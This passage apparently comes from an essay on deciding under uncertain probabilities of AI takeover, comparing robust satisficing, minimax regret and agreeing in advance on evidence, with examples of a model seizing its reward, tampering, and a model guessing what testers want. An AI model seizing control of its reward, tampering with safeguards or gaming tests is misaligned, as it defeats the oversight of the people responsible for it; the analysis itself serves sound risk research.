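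The separate machine easily passes such a test. For stopping, suppose informed people's estimates of the probability of a seizure of power run from 0.1% to 20%. Stopping is better than continuing in every future where the true probability is above 2%. That is 90% of the futures if the analysts space them evenly between 0.1% and 20%, but only 43% if they space them evenly on a logarithmic scale.

This supports a concern that Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) raise in *Tough enough?* about "robust satisficing", the rule of choosing what does well enough across the widest range of futures. They ask whether the rule is attractive only because people who use it implicitly assign probabilities. People who count futures are treating them as equally likely, even if they don't say so.

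Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse your choice turns out than the best available one. At 0.1%, stopping costs $200 billion and saves an expected $10 billion, so the regret is $190 billion. At 20%, continuing carries a regret of $1.8 trillion, so under this rule you would stop. If the highest estimate were 3%, the regret from continuing would be at most $100 billion and you would continue. The choice changes when the highest estimate passes 3.9%, so a single extreme forecast can determine it.

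A more promising approach is to agree in advance what evidence would change the decision. In an earlier example, a model was 20 times more likely to take its reward in an honest test if advanced agents will seize lasting control of their reward than if they won't. If a model did take it, someone who had put the chance of lasting control at 1% would raise it to about 17%, well above break-even, and someone who had put it at 0.1% would raise it to just under 2%. People who disagree about whether to stop today could therefore agree to stop, or at least to consider it seriously, if a model takes the reward.

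The agreement depends on the quality of the test. If the model may have guessed what the testers wanted, the result could be only twice as likely under the worrying hypothesis as under the alternative, which would raise a prior probability of 0.1% to about 0.2%.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

Friedman and Savage would say that none of this avoids probabilities, because any choice reveals one. A company that pays $20,000 for the separate machine must think the chance of tampering is above 0.125%, given the costs in the table.

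But that choice shows only that the company puts the chance at 0.125% or higher. If it would also refuse to pay $1.6 million for the same protection, it must put the chance below 10%. The company could make both choices with any probability in that range in mind, or with no exact probability at all.

A defender of exact probabilities could try to find the company's probability by changing the price until the company was indifferent. If that happened at $200,000, the implied probability would be 1.25%. This works only if the company is indifferent at a single price. Its managers might be unable to decide at $200,000, and still unable after a $100 discount. If they had been exactly indifferent before, the discount should have made them buy. Their hesitation suggests that they have a range of probabilities instead of an exact one.

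The objection is still partly right, because the managers who buy the machine are judging that tampering is more likely than 1 in 800. If they had no idea whether the chance was one in ten or one in a billion, they couldn't make even that judgement, and comparing costs wouldn't help them decide whether to spend the $20,000.
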